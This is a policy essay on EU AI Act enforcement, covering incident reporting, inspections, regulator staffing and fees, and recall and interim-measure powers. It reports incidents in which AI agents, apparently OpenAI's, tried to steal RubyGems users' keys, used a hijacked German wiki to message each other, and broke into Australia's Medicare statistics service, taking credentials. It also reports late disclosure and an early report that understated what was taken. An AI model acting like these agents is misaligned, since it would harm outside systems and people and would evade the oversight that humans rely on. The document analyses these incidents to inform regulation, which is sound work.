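RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days, and a member of its security team called the uploads a major malicious attack. Security companies were puzzled, because the packages mostly fetched public documents from the websites of British local authorities.

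Four months later, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a language model had evidently written them. According to Kitts and colleagues, the agents ran their own code on a related website's computers and tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw that was unknown at the time. The researchers could not tell whether the theft succeeded because they had only the public packages and not the agents' reasoning.

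OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt to exploit security flaws. Both accounts can be true. The task was harmless, but an agent that cannot find a council document may still try something harmful to get it.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, notes that OpenAI had apparently not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Either the company could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it found the attack and kept quiet, and Willison considers both bad. In July, RubyGems closed the flaw that the agents had tried to use more than two months earlier. An early report from OpenAI might have shortened that delay.

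The second group of agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, though its leadership had known for weeks. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

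It is still unclear whether OpenAI met its duty to report the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He would not say when it arrived, so we can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident at all. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

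The Code's five-day limit may not have applied to the wiki, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage. A legal duty to report near misses would have removed that doubt. If OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing, the duty would also have given the AI Office a warning in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Medicare portal

The third case is better documented, because the Australian government has published almost 100 pages of messages about it. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI asked an internal model to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model could not find the figure, so it broke into the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that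 the model ran commands, took internal files and login credentials, and left its own files behind. OpenAI says the model did not access any patient's records.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare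 portal, and a late email* (2026).

| | RubyGems | German wiki | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | May and June, mostly 11–12 May | From May, for two months | 18 June |
| OpenAI aware | Not public | Weeks before 5 September | By 12 August |
| Report to an authority | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | Date not public; accounts conflict | 10 September |
| Publication | 11 September, by researchers | 4 September, by researchers | About 24 September, by the prime minister |

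The email came 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its model had done, then waited at least 29 more before sending the email. A five-day limit like the one in the Code would have brought the email forward 24 days to 17 August, still 60 days after the break-in. A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident, so a law also has to require someone to read the logs.

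OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a full account, and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It did not tell two other agencies, whose websites its models had accessed, until 18 and 24 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, "We also should have handled our response better," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

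Early reports can also be wrong. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The company's later statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that had closed the case after the email would have left stolen passwords in use. The Code's updates, due every four weeks, are meant to catch such corrections, but that is a long time to leave a stolen password unchanged.

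OpenAI has since begun to publish cases voluntarily. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months, and Fortune counted 19 published cases by mid-October. A case can be reported even if it caused no damage, so the framework works rather like a near-miss scheme. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish and when, and it can end the scheme at any time. In Australia, the company has promised a taskforce of independent local experts that will propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

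### Complaints, insiders and scientific alerts

If a provider fails to notice or report a problem, an authority depends on other people to raise it. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to investigate it or give the complainant a decision. Complaints work best when victims can see what happened to them, but applicants rejected by the CV screener cannot see this.

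In August the European Commission announced three channels for contacting the AI Office. The public can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can report breaches through a secure whistleblower tool. None of these would have clearly suited RubyGems, which was neither a customer of OpenAI nor an employee, and the agents may have run on a model that was not for sale. The Office should add a channel for victims and outside researchers, and staff should monitor it at all hours, including weekends.

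Insiders can report problems that no test would reveal. The OpenAI team that saw the first signs of trouble in late May knew more than any regulator did. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, so employers may not dismiss or demote them for reporting. That protection is strongest for staff in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can also report to Brussels, but may have to rely on American law if the company retaliates.

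An employee also has to believe that the company is breaking the law. Because the definition of a serious incident is so vague, a cautious engineer may well decide that a strange message on an internal server doesn't need to be reported to the AI Office. A near-miss scheme would help with this too, because employees would only have to report what happened.

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model should be classified as posing systemic risk but has not been. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts, but the Office does not have to act on it.

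The panel can issue these alerts without waiting for harm or relying on the provider's honesty, so it could have based one on the RubyGems packages, which anyone could download. However, its members have other jobs, and it had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission described it in August. Legislators could at least require the Office to answer each alert in writing within a month.

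### Inspections without a complaint

The EU's general market surveillance law lets authorities open investigations without waiting for a tip. They can also inspect companies unannounced, which the auditors of PIP's breast implants never did. Such inspections find problems that nobody has an interest in reporting. They also influence companies that the inspectors never visit, if a visit is likely enough.

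The chance of getting caught needed to deter a firm depends on the fine. In the example from the first section, a €15 million fine deterred the firm only if that chance was above 20%. Suppose a national authority supervises 1,000 high-risk systems and each inspector can check 12 a year. Ten inspectors would check 120 systems, or 12%, and the firm would still do better to skip the precaution. Seventeen inspectors would check 204 systems, or 20.4%, which would be enough to deter the firm if every check found the missing precaution. The seven extra salaries might cost less than €1 million a year, a small sum compared with the harm in that example.

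Authorities can find more problems by choosing which providers to inspect. They could visit those that report far fewer incidents than their competitors, since a large company that never reports a near miss has probably not been looking for them. They should still pick some providers at random, because companies would otherwise learn what prompts an inspection.

### Who does the watching

Each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025, and one authority must be the single point of contact for other states and the public. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). A country missing from the list may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities. But in August 2026, a year after the deadline, the Commission was still reminding governments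 to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

The delay in the high-risk rules gives these authorities time to recruit, but it doesn't entirely excuse them, because they have had to enforce the bans on harmful practices and some of the transparency rules since August 2026. People in a country without a working authority have no obvious place to file a complaint.

The AI Office has the opposite problem, because the July amendments put it in charge of many AI systems as well as general-purpose models. Concentrating this work makes sense, since the same officials can trace a fault from the model to the product, and companies cannot seek out the most lenient of 27 authorities. But if the office is overworked, all of this work can be delayed.

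Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. One of them, Benifei, complained after the Hugging Face break-in that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". In July the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and can call on the 60 members of the scientific panel.

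Thirty-six people supply 432 person-months a year (36 × 12). If a thorough evaluation takes 15 person-months, for example five people working for three months, they can complete at most 28 a year, and only if they do nothing else. The figure of 15 person-months is invented for illustration, as are the other figures in the table.

| How the unit spends its time | Person-months left for evaluations | Evaluations a year |
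| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations only | 432 | 28 |
| A quarter of the time goes on leave, training and guidance | 324 | 21 |
| It also handles 100 incident reports, at half a month each | 274 | 18 |
| It also reads 1,000 near-miss reports, at one working day each | 224 | 14 |

If ten developers each released three important models a year, the unit would have 30 to consider and time to evaluate about half of them. A single investigation like the one into OpenAI could occupy the staff needed for several evaluations. Near-miss reporting therefore needs its own staff, because otherwise the Office would have to run fewer tests to get earlier warnings.

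Not every model needs 15 person-months, and software can run many tests and sort incoming reports. The Office could use AI for part of this work, but it should be careful about relying on a developer's model to judge that developer's incidents.

### Paying for supervision

The simplest source of money is the public budget, which leaves the authority independent of the companies it supervises. But budgets change slowly, and public pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for engineers. Fees from companies can grow with the industry. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its budget from fees, and American drugmakers have helped pay for the review of their own products since 1992.

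Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. For AI developers, a fee on revenue would work better, because a developer can have high revenue but still make a loss, and would then pay nothing under a fee on income. If the developers of systemic-risk models had combined revenue of €100 billion, a fee of 0.02% would raise €20 million, enough for 100 specialists at €200,000 each, including their equipment and offices.

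An authority may come to treat the companies that pay it as its customers. American drugmakers negotiate with the regulator every five years over how fast it should review their products. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the regulator's staff disputed the data. A compulsory fee that parliament sets, with no promises of speed in return, would avoid most of this risk. This arrangement resembles the common fund for auditors.

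Secondments, in which an expert works for the authority for a year or two and then returns to an employer, are faster than recruitment. Experts from universities or other countries' authorities raise few problems. An engineer on loan from an AI company knows where to look, but may hesitate to embarrass a future boss and could share the authority's test methods with the company. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Seconded company staff could train inspectors and build tools, but they shouldn't evaluate their employer or its competitors.

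National authorities can share scarce expertise because they may ask members of the scientific panel for help, sometimes for a fee. Malta, for example, does not have to hire its own specialist in biological weapons. But the panel's capacity is limited. If each of its 60 experts gave 20 working days a year, they would supply 60 person-months, enough for four more evaluations, which the AI Office and 27 countries would have to share.

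Authorities that take no money from companies can still come to depend on them for engineers, models and incident reports. A modest budget for outside researchers would reduce that dependence. Kitts and colleagues worked out from public files who had probably attacked RubyGems, while the AI Office had no formal report from OpenAI. A few grants, and two or three officials to compare unexplained cyberattacks with what AI agents are known to do, would cost far less than another evaluation team.

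## Ordering a restriction, withdrawal or recall

A warning gives an authority reason to examine an AI system, but taking the system off the market requires stronger grounds. People may get hurt while officials wait for proof, but acting on every rumour would repeatedly deprive customers of harmless products. The mildest order is a restriction, such as a ban on one of the system's functions. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also disables or brings back the copies that customers already have.

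### How much evidence is enough

Officials can start from a simple rule, which is to act if the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the order divided by the harm it would avert. Let *p* be the probability that the system does the harm if nobody intervenes, *C* the cost of the order, *H* the harm, and *r* the share of the harm that the order would avert. The order is worth making when

*p > C / (r × H)*

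Suppose criminals might use the agent from the first section to shut down payment systems and do €2 billion of damage (all figures here are invented). Suspending the agent for a month would cost its developer and customers €30 million and prevent 75% of the damage, or €1.5 billion. The suspension is worth ordering if the probability of the attack is above 2% (€30 million divided by €1.5 billion).

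An authority that followed this rule would often suspend harmless products. At a probability of 3%, 97 out of 100 suspensions would prove unnecessary. The policy would still be worthwhile, because the 100 suspensions would cost €3 billion and avert €4.5 billion of damage. But the threshold depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Order is worthwhile above |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2% |
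| Every unnecessary order does another €20 million of damage, for example because customers never return | 3.3% |
| The authority withdraws the agent permanently, at a cost of €240 million | 16% |
| A month of testing would settle the question, and only a tenth of the avoidable damage would occur in that month | 20% |

A permanent withdrawal needs much stronger evidence than a suspension because it costs more and the authority cannot easily undo it. Officials can therefore begin with a suspension and move to a withdrawal if later evidence supports it.

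In the last row, the authority could leave the agent on sale while testing it. Suspending it for that month would still cost €30 million but would avert only €150 million of damage, so the threshold would be 20%. If all the damage could occur within the month, the authority would gain nothing by waiting and the threshold would stay at 2%.

Regulators usually have to use tests and incident reports to estimate the probability that an agent is dangerous. Suppose that one agent in 200 is dangerous, and that an evaluation flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 20,000 agents, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 995 of the 19,900 safe ones. A flagged agent would therefore have an 8.3% chance of being dangerous. That is enough for a suspension in the basic example but not for a permanent withdrawal. If the damage would build up slowly, it would be better to test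 the agent again before acting.

These estimates will be rough, and the developer, who knows most about the cost of an order, has a reason to exaggerate it. The rule also works less well for the CV screener. If tests have shown that it marks down parents, the harm is already happening, and a sum in euros is a poor measure of unequal treatment.

### Hypothetical risks and proportionality

The rule gives strange results for enormous harms. If the possible damage were €2 trillion, a suspension would be worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeded 0.002%, which nobody can reliably tell from zero. Officials could then justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster.

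EU courts prevent this through the way they apply the *precautionary principle*, which allows authorities to act before a risk is certain. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk, and Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged the ban in court. In 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld it. The court held that authorities need not wait for conclusive proof but cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the belief that the risk exists.

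A log showing that an agent broke into another company's servers during a test would probably meet this standard, even if nobody could say how often it would happen again, but an essay arguing that agents could one day attack power stations would not.

A law can also require stronger evidence of risk than the precautionary principle does. Italy banned the cultivation of a genetically modified maize in 2013, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that EU food law allowed such emergency measures only where a serious risk was evident, and that the precautionary principle could not lower that standard. The evidence a regulator needs under the AI Act therefore depends on the wording of each power.

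Orders must also be proportionate. An order must be able to reduce the risk, and the authority must choose the least burdensome measure that would work. Even that measure's burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit.

The threshold rule can help with this choice. Suppose that switching off the agent's ability to run code would cost €3 million and avert 60% of the damage, or €1.2 billion. That restriction is worthwhile if the probability of the damage is above 0.25%. A full suspension would cost €27 million more and avert another €300 million of damage, so it is worth the extra cost only if the probability is above 9%. Between those two probabilities, the authority should switch off the function and leave the rest of the agent running.

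### Which powers require a breach

EU law has five main routes to an order. Some require the authority to establish that a company has broken the Act, while others require only a risk.

| Power | Applies to | What the authority must establish | Who reviews the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 79 | Systems under national supervision | A breach | National courts; the Commission if there is a dispute |
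| Article 82 | High-risk systems that comply with the Act | A risk | National courts and the Commission |
| Articles 75a to 75c | Systems under the AI Office | A breach for a formal decision; a risk can be enough under general market surveillance powers | EU courts |
| Article 93 | General-purpose models | A breach, or serious concern about a systemic risk; no separate test for a recall | EU courts |
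| Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 | General-purpose models | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | EU courts |

### Orders by national authorities

Under the AI Act's *Article 79*, a national market surveillance authority goes through four steps.

1. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.
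2. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter limit.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures on its own national market, such as a ban or a recall, and inform the Commission and the other member states.
4. The Commission and the other countries' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

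The evaluation has no deadline. Before making an order, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though in an urgent case it can hear the company after making the order. If the case is not urgent, a dangerous system could stay on sale for five weeks after the evaluation ends.

An objection starts the *Union safeguard procedure* in Article 81. The Commission consults the authority and the company, and must decide within six months of being told about the national measure, or within 60 days for a banned practice. If it finds the measure justified, all member states must restrict the system. If not, the country that imposed the measure must lift it. This stops one country from shutting out a product indefinitely on weak grounds, but six months is a long time for the other 26 countries to wait if the danger is real.

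Under Article 79, an authority can start an evaluation because of a risk, but it can issue the order only if it finds a breach. This protects companies that follow the rules, and it works well as long as the rules cover the danger. Article 82 applies to high-risk systems that comply but still pose a risk. The authority must consult the relevant fundamental-rights body and require the company to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

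The CV screener could be such a case if its provider had set itself the lax limit of 90%. A national authority that found no breach could still use Article 82 to make the provider narrow the gap between parents and other applicants.

But Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. For other systems that comply with the Act, authorities must rely on the general market surveillance law of 2019, which lets them act against products that may endanger the health or safety of their users. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer may not endanger its users. Legislators could close this gap by extending Article 82 to all AI systems.

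### Orders by the AI Office

The European Union added Article 75a in July 2026 to give the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, such as the agent. The Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It then sends the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering, and can adopt a decision ordering the company to comply within a reasonable period.

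The company can avoid that decision by offering commitments, which the Office can make binding. If the company breaks them, the Office can fine the company and reopen the case. The Office can also use the corrective measures in the general market surveillance law, which include warnings, recalls and making a product inoperable. Before restricting or recalling a system, the Office must notify the national authority for that market.

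Companies that ignore an order face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the total after 219 days would equal a single fine of 3% of annual turnover. Because the total grows each day, the company has a reason to comply quickly, which a single fine for past conduct doesn't provide.

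The new arrangement is weaker when a national authority is the first to see the danger. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for these systems, so the national authority has to ask it to act. The Office must reply without undue delay, but it can take up to four months just to say whether it will use its powers. An agent could do a lot of damage in that time. The law should require an answer within a few days if the national authority explains why the case is urgent.

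### Orders on models

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a model's provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The word "request" sounds voluntary, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. (For a model that is not yet on the market, there is also the unresolved dispute over the Act's scope.)

The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The Article sets no similar condition for a recall, and requires only that all the measures be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore argue that it may order a recall without establishing a breach or completing an evaluation. But it would be odd for the most severe measure to require less evidence than a milder one, and a court would probably expect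 at least the same level of concern.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a structured dialogue usually comes before an order under Article 93. The provider can use it to offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This can produce a better remedy than one the Commission designs itself, since the provider knows its model. But the Article sets no time limit, so a provider could prolong the dialogue while its model stays on sale. The dialogue is optional, and the Commission should skip it or set a short deadline when the danger is urgent.

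Under Article 101, the maximum fine for model providers is the same as for most other breaches of the Act. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. Unlike the rules for systems, the Article does not provide for daily penalties.

The Commission's power to impose fines under Article 101 did not apply until 2 August 2026, and EU law forbids retroactive penalties, so OpenAI could challenge a fine for the July break-in at Hugging Face. A fine for a failure that continued after 2 August would be harder to challenge. An order under Article 93 avoids the problem because it deals with what the model might do next.

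### Interim measures and their legal basis

Because a full investigation can take many months, the European Commission has also given itself an emergency power in Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation. It can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, and can keep a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of infringement, which means that the evidence of a breach looks sufficient at first sight. The Article sets no maximum duration for the measures.

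The Commission's authority to create this power by itself is doubtful. An implementing act fills in the details of a law that the European Parliament and the member states have passed, and must not add essential new elements to it. The implementing regulation cites as its basis Article 92(6) of the AI Act, on how the Commission conducts evaluations, and Article 101(6), on the procedure for fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, and the regulation's recitals do not explain them. By contrast, the Digital Services Act and the EU's main competition regulation contain their interim powers in the law itself, and both require the measures to last for a specified period.

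The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or recall a model, so an interim order arguably just uses that power earlier. It can also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to order interim measures although the competition regulation of the time did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective, but it required the measures to be urgent, temporary and limited to what the situation demanded.

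A later case weakens that argument. In 1984 the Court annulled an interim order that required Ford to resume supplying right-hand-drive cars to German dealers, because the Commission could not have ordered this in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act can end only in a fine, so a provider could argue that the Commission cannot use them to withdraw a model as an interim measure.

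The Commission would be safest if it based an urgent order on Article 93 as well, and set an end date. Using Article 93 would also help with enforcement, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring an Article 93 measure but does not mention interim measures. It would be better still if legislators added the power to order interim measures to the Act, limited each order to perhaps three months, and allowed an extension only if the Commission presents new evidence.

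A provider can ask the EU courts to suspend an order while they hear its case, but it must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales are rarely enough. Pfizer asked for a suspension in 1999 and was refused, so its antibiotic stayed off the market for the three years before the judgment.

### What authorities can enforce now

National authorities already have the procedure in Article 79, but few rules to enforce with it. The Act's requirements for high-risk hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so the software company cannot breach them before then. Authorities have no obvious way to use Article 82 instead, because the EU also postponed the definition of a high-risk system.

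Authorities can enforce the transparency rules and the bans. One ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, applies to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers apps intended for this purpose, and other image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. An authority can therefore act once tests show that the safeguards don't work, without waiting for a victim. If a national measure follows, the shorter limits of 30 and 60 days apply.

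Other laws fill some of the gap. Medical and product safety authorities keep their existing powers, and the EU's general product safety law covers many consumer products. For the CV screener, data protection law is probably the quickest route. A data protection authority can order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, and an AI product that ranks people cannot run without that data.

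### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT before the AI Act existed. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the Garante then issued an emergency ban. The order, dated 30 March, required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages.

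OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. The restored service had more information about privacy, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and an age check.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the ban's effect by comparing the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while more people there used tools for getting around internet blocks. Within days, the ban was probably less disruptive and less effective than it looked.

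The Garante's temporary ban was a mixed success as an emergency measure. It got OpenAI to make changes within a month, after which the Garante lifted it. But OpenAI had already repaired the fault that exposed users' conversations, and the ban could not undo the collection of training data. The Garante might have obtained the same changes by setting a short deadline and threatening a ban.

The Garante took much longer to impose a fine, which a court later annulled. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) lists the main grounds as inadequate legal basis for training and lack of transparency. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the emergency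 order.

PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court based its judgment almost entirely on Italy's lack of jurisdiction. The court did not clear OpenAI of the allegations. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, but it set one up in Ireland during the investigation. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment normally takes the lead.

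The same problem could arise under the AI Act, which also divides responsibility between authorities. If a national authority ordered the withdrawal of an agent that only the AI Office may supervise, a court could annul the order, however dangerous the agent was. Authorities should therefore settle who is responsible before an emergency, at least for the most widely used products.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular around the world. On 28 January 2025 it asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. No court is known to have ruled on that order.

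The Garante had little reason to expect voluntary changes from a company that denied being subject to the law, so the case for an immediate order was stronger than it had been against OpenAI. But the order was less effective. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could keep it, and the website stayed reachable at first. Anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's main model and run it on their own computers, where the Garante's order to the company had no effect.

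### Recalling a hosted model

On 11 September 2026, the day researchers published their account of the RubyGems attack, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen. The day before, the EU's cybersecurity agency was reported to have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for testing. But by early December, according to Stanciuc, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies.

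A provider can disable a hosted model for everyone within minutes because the model runs on computers that the provider or its partners control, whereas a car recall depends on thousands of owners taking their cars to a garage. A withdrawal order has to cover every route to the model, including the provider's own app, the interface for software developers and any cloud companies that offer the model. It should also require the provider to keep a sealed copy of the model and the logs, because investigators will otherwise have nothing to test.

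The main difficulty is that thousands of other products may depend on the model. A hospital that uses one of them to sort urgent cases, for example, needs time to switch. The authority could give such customers a few more days than everyone else, or let the provider replace the model with an earlier version that doesn't have the same fault.

Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises developers to build their products so that they can switch models just by changing settings. He points to the US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as evidence of how quickly models can become unavailable. (The Commission responded that such controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).) Easier switching also helps regulators, because an order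 then causes less disruption and they need less evidence to justify it.

The Commission's orders cover only the EU market, so they protect Europeans from some dangers better than others. Withdrawing the CV screener from Europe would protect applicants to European employers, but if the agent were withdrawn, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European bank. In the example from the start of this section, suppose that an EU-only suspension cost €12 million and averted only 15% of the damage, or €300 million. It would be much cheaper than the worldwide suspension, but it would be worthwhile only if the probability of the damage were above 4%, twice the threshold for the worldwide suspension.

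### Recalling downloaded weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot switch off the copies. An authority can order the developer to stop distributing the model and tell European companies to stop using it. If there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk, the general market surveillance law also lets authorities order online content about a product to be removed or access to that content to be restricted, which might cover a download page.

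None of this retrieves the copies people have already downloaded. If people download a model 5,000 times a day and the page disappears after ten days, 50,000 copies remain, and any one of their owners can publish the model again. Platforms could look for the file by its hash, but changing a single weight gives the file a new hash.

A recall can still work after a model's weights are published if the danger comes from people who obey the law. Most employers would stop using a biased CV screener built on downloaded weights if an authority told them to, because they can be traced and have reputations to protect. A criminal who uses the same weights to break into banks would ignore the order. For that kind of danger, *r* is close to zero after publication, and a recall would be ineffective however strong the evidence for it.

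The law takes some account of this. In a recital on the new ban on intimate images, the European Union says that the corrective measures it expects from a provider depend on how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Requiring a provider to do the impossible would be unreasonable, but if publishing the weights reduces what it must do afterwards, the authority should look more closely at what it did beforehand.

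An order to postpone publication is much more useful than a recall. If the model turns out to be safe, the order does little harm, because the developer can publish a month later and meanwhile offer a hosted version if that version poses no similar danger. The Commission's interim power explicitly covers keeping a model off the market. To use it, the Commission would need evidence of an apparent breach, such as a missing risk evaluation, before the developer uploads the weights.

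## Requiring permission before release: licences, approvals and lighter alternatives

Under a permission rule, a developer cannot release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough, so the authority can keep a model off the market without finding a breach. Few countries require this for AI, but several have milder controls, and bills now in Congress would introduce most of the stricter ones.

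### Six controls on a release

| Control | What the developer does | Who has to prove the case | If the authority stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published framework | Describes its precautions and follows them | Authority, after the fact | Release goes ahead |
| Notification | Tells the authority about the model | Authority | Release goes ahead |
| Notify and wait | Gives notice or access, then waits a fixed time | Authority, before time runs out | Release goes ahead when time runs out |
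| Safety case | Submits a structured argument that the system is safe enough | Developer | Depends on whether the law requires acceptance |
| Approval | Applies for permission for each product | Developer | No release |
| Licence | Applies for permission to carry on the activity at all | Developer, and again at renewal | The activity cannot start |

American commentators often call the fifth control "licensing" too. The difference between this and licensing a company matters because an authority can revoke a company's licence for bad conduct, whatever its latest model is like.

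When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows an agent one harmful failure in 2,000 uses (0.05%). As in the earlier audit example, 3,000 tests without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 0.1%. If the developer had to prove compliance, it would need about 3,000 more tests without a failure before it could sell the agent. If the authority had to prove a violation instead, the agent would already be on sale, and the tests would give the authority no evidence against it.

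Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, so a drug could reach the market because a reviewer was too busy to act. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the law in 1962, and new drugs have needed the FDA's explicit approval since then.

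AI authorities are likely to be busy, and without enough staff a permission rule becomes either a formality or a ban. In the earlier staffing example, the AI Office had time for 14 evaluations a year while developers released 30 important models. If silence from the office counted as approval, 16 models a year would go on sale unexamined. If it counted as refusal, 16 would still be waiting at the end of the first year, more than a year's work, and the queue would keep growing.

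### Safety cases

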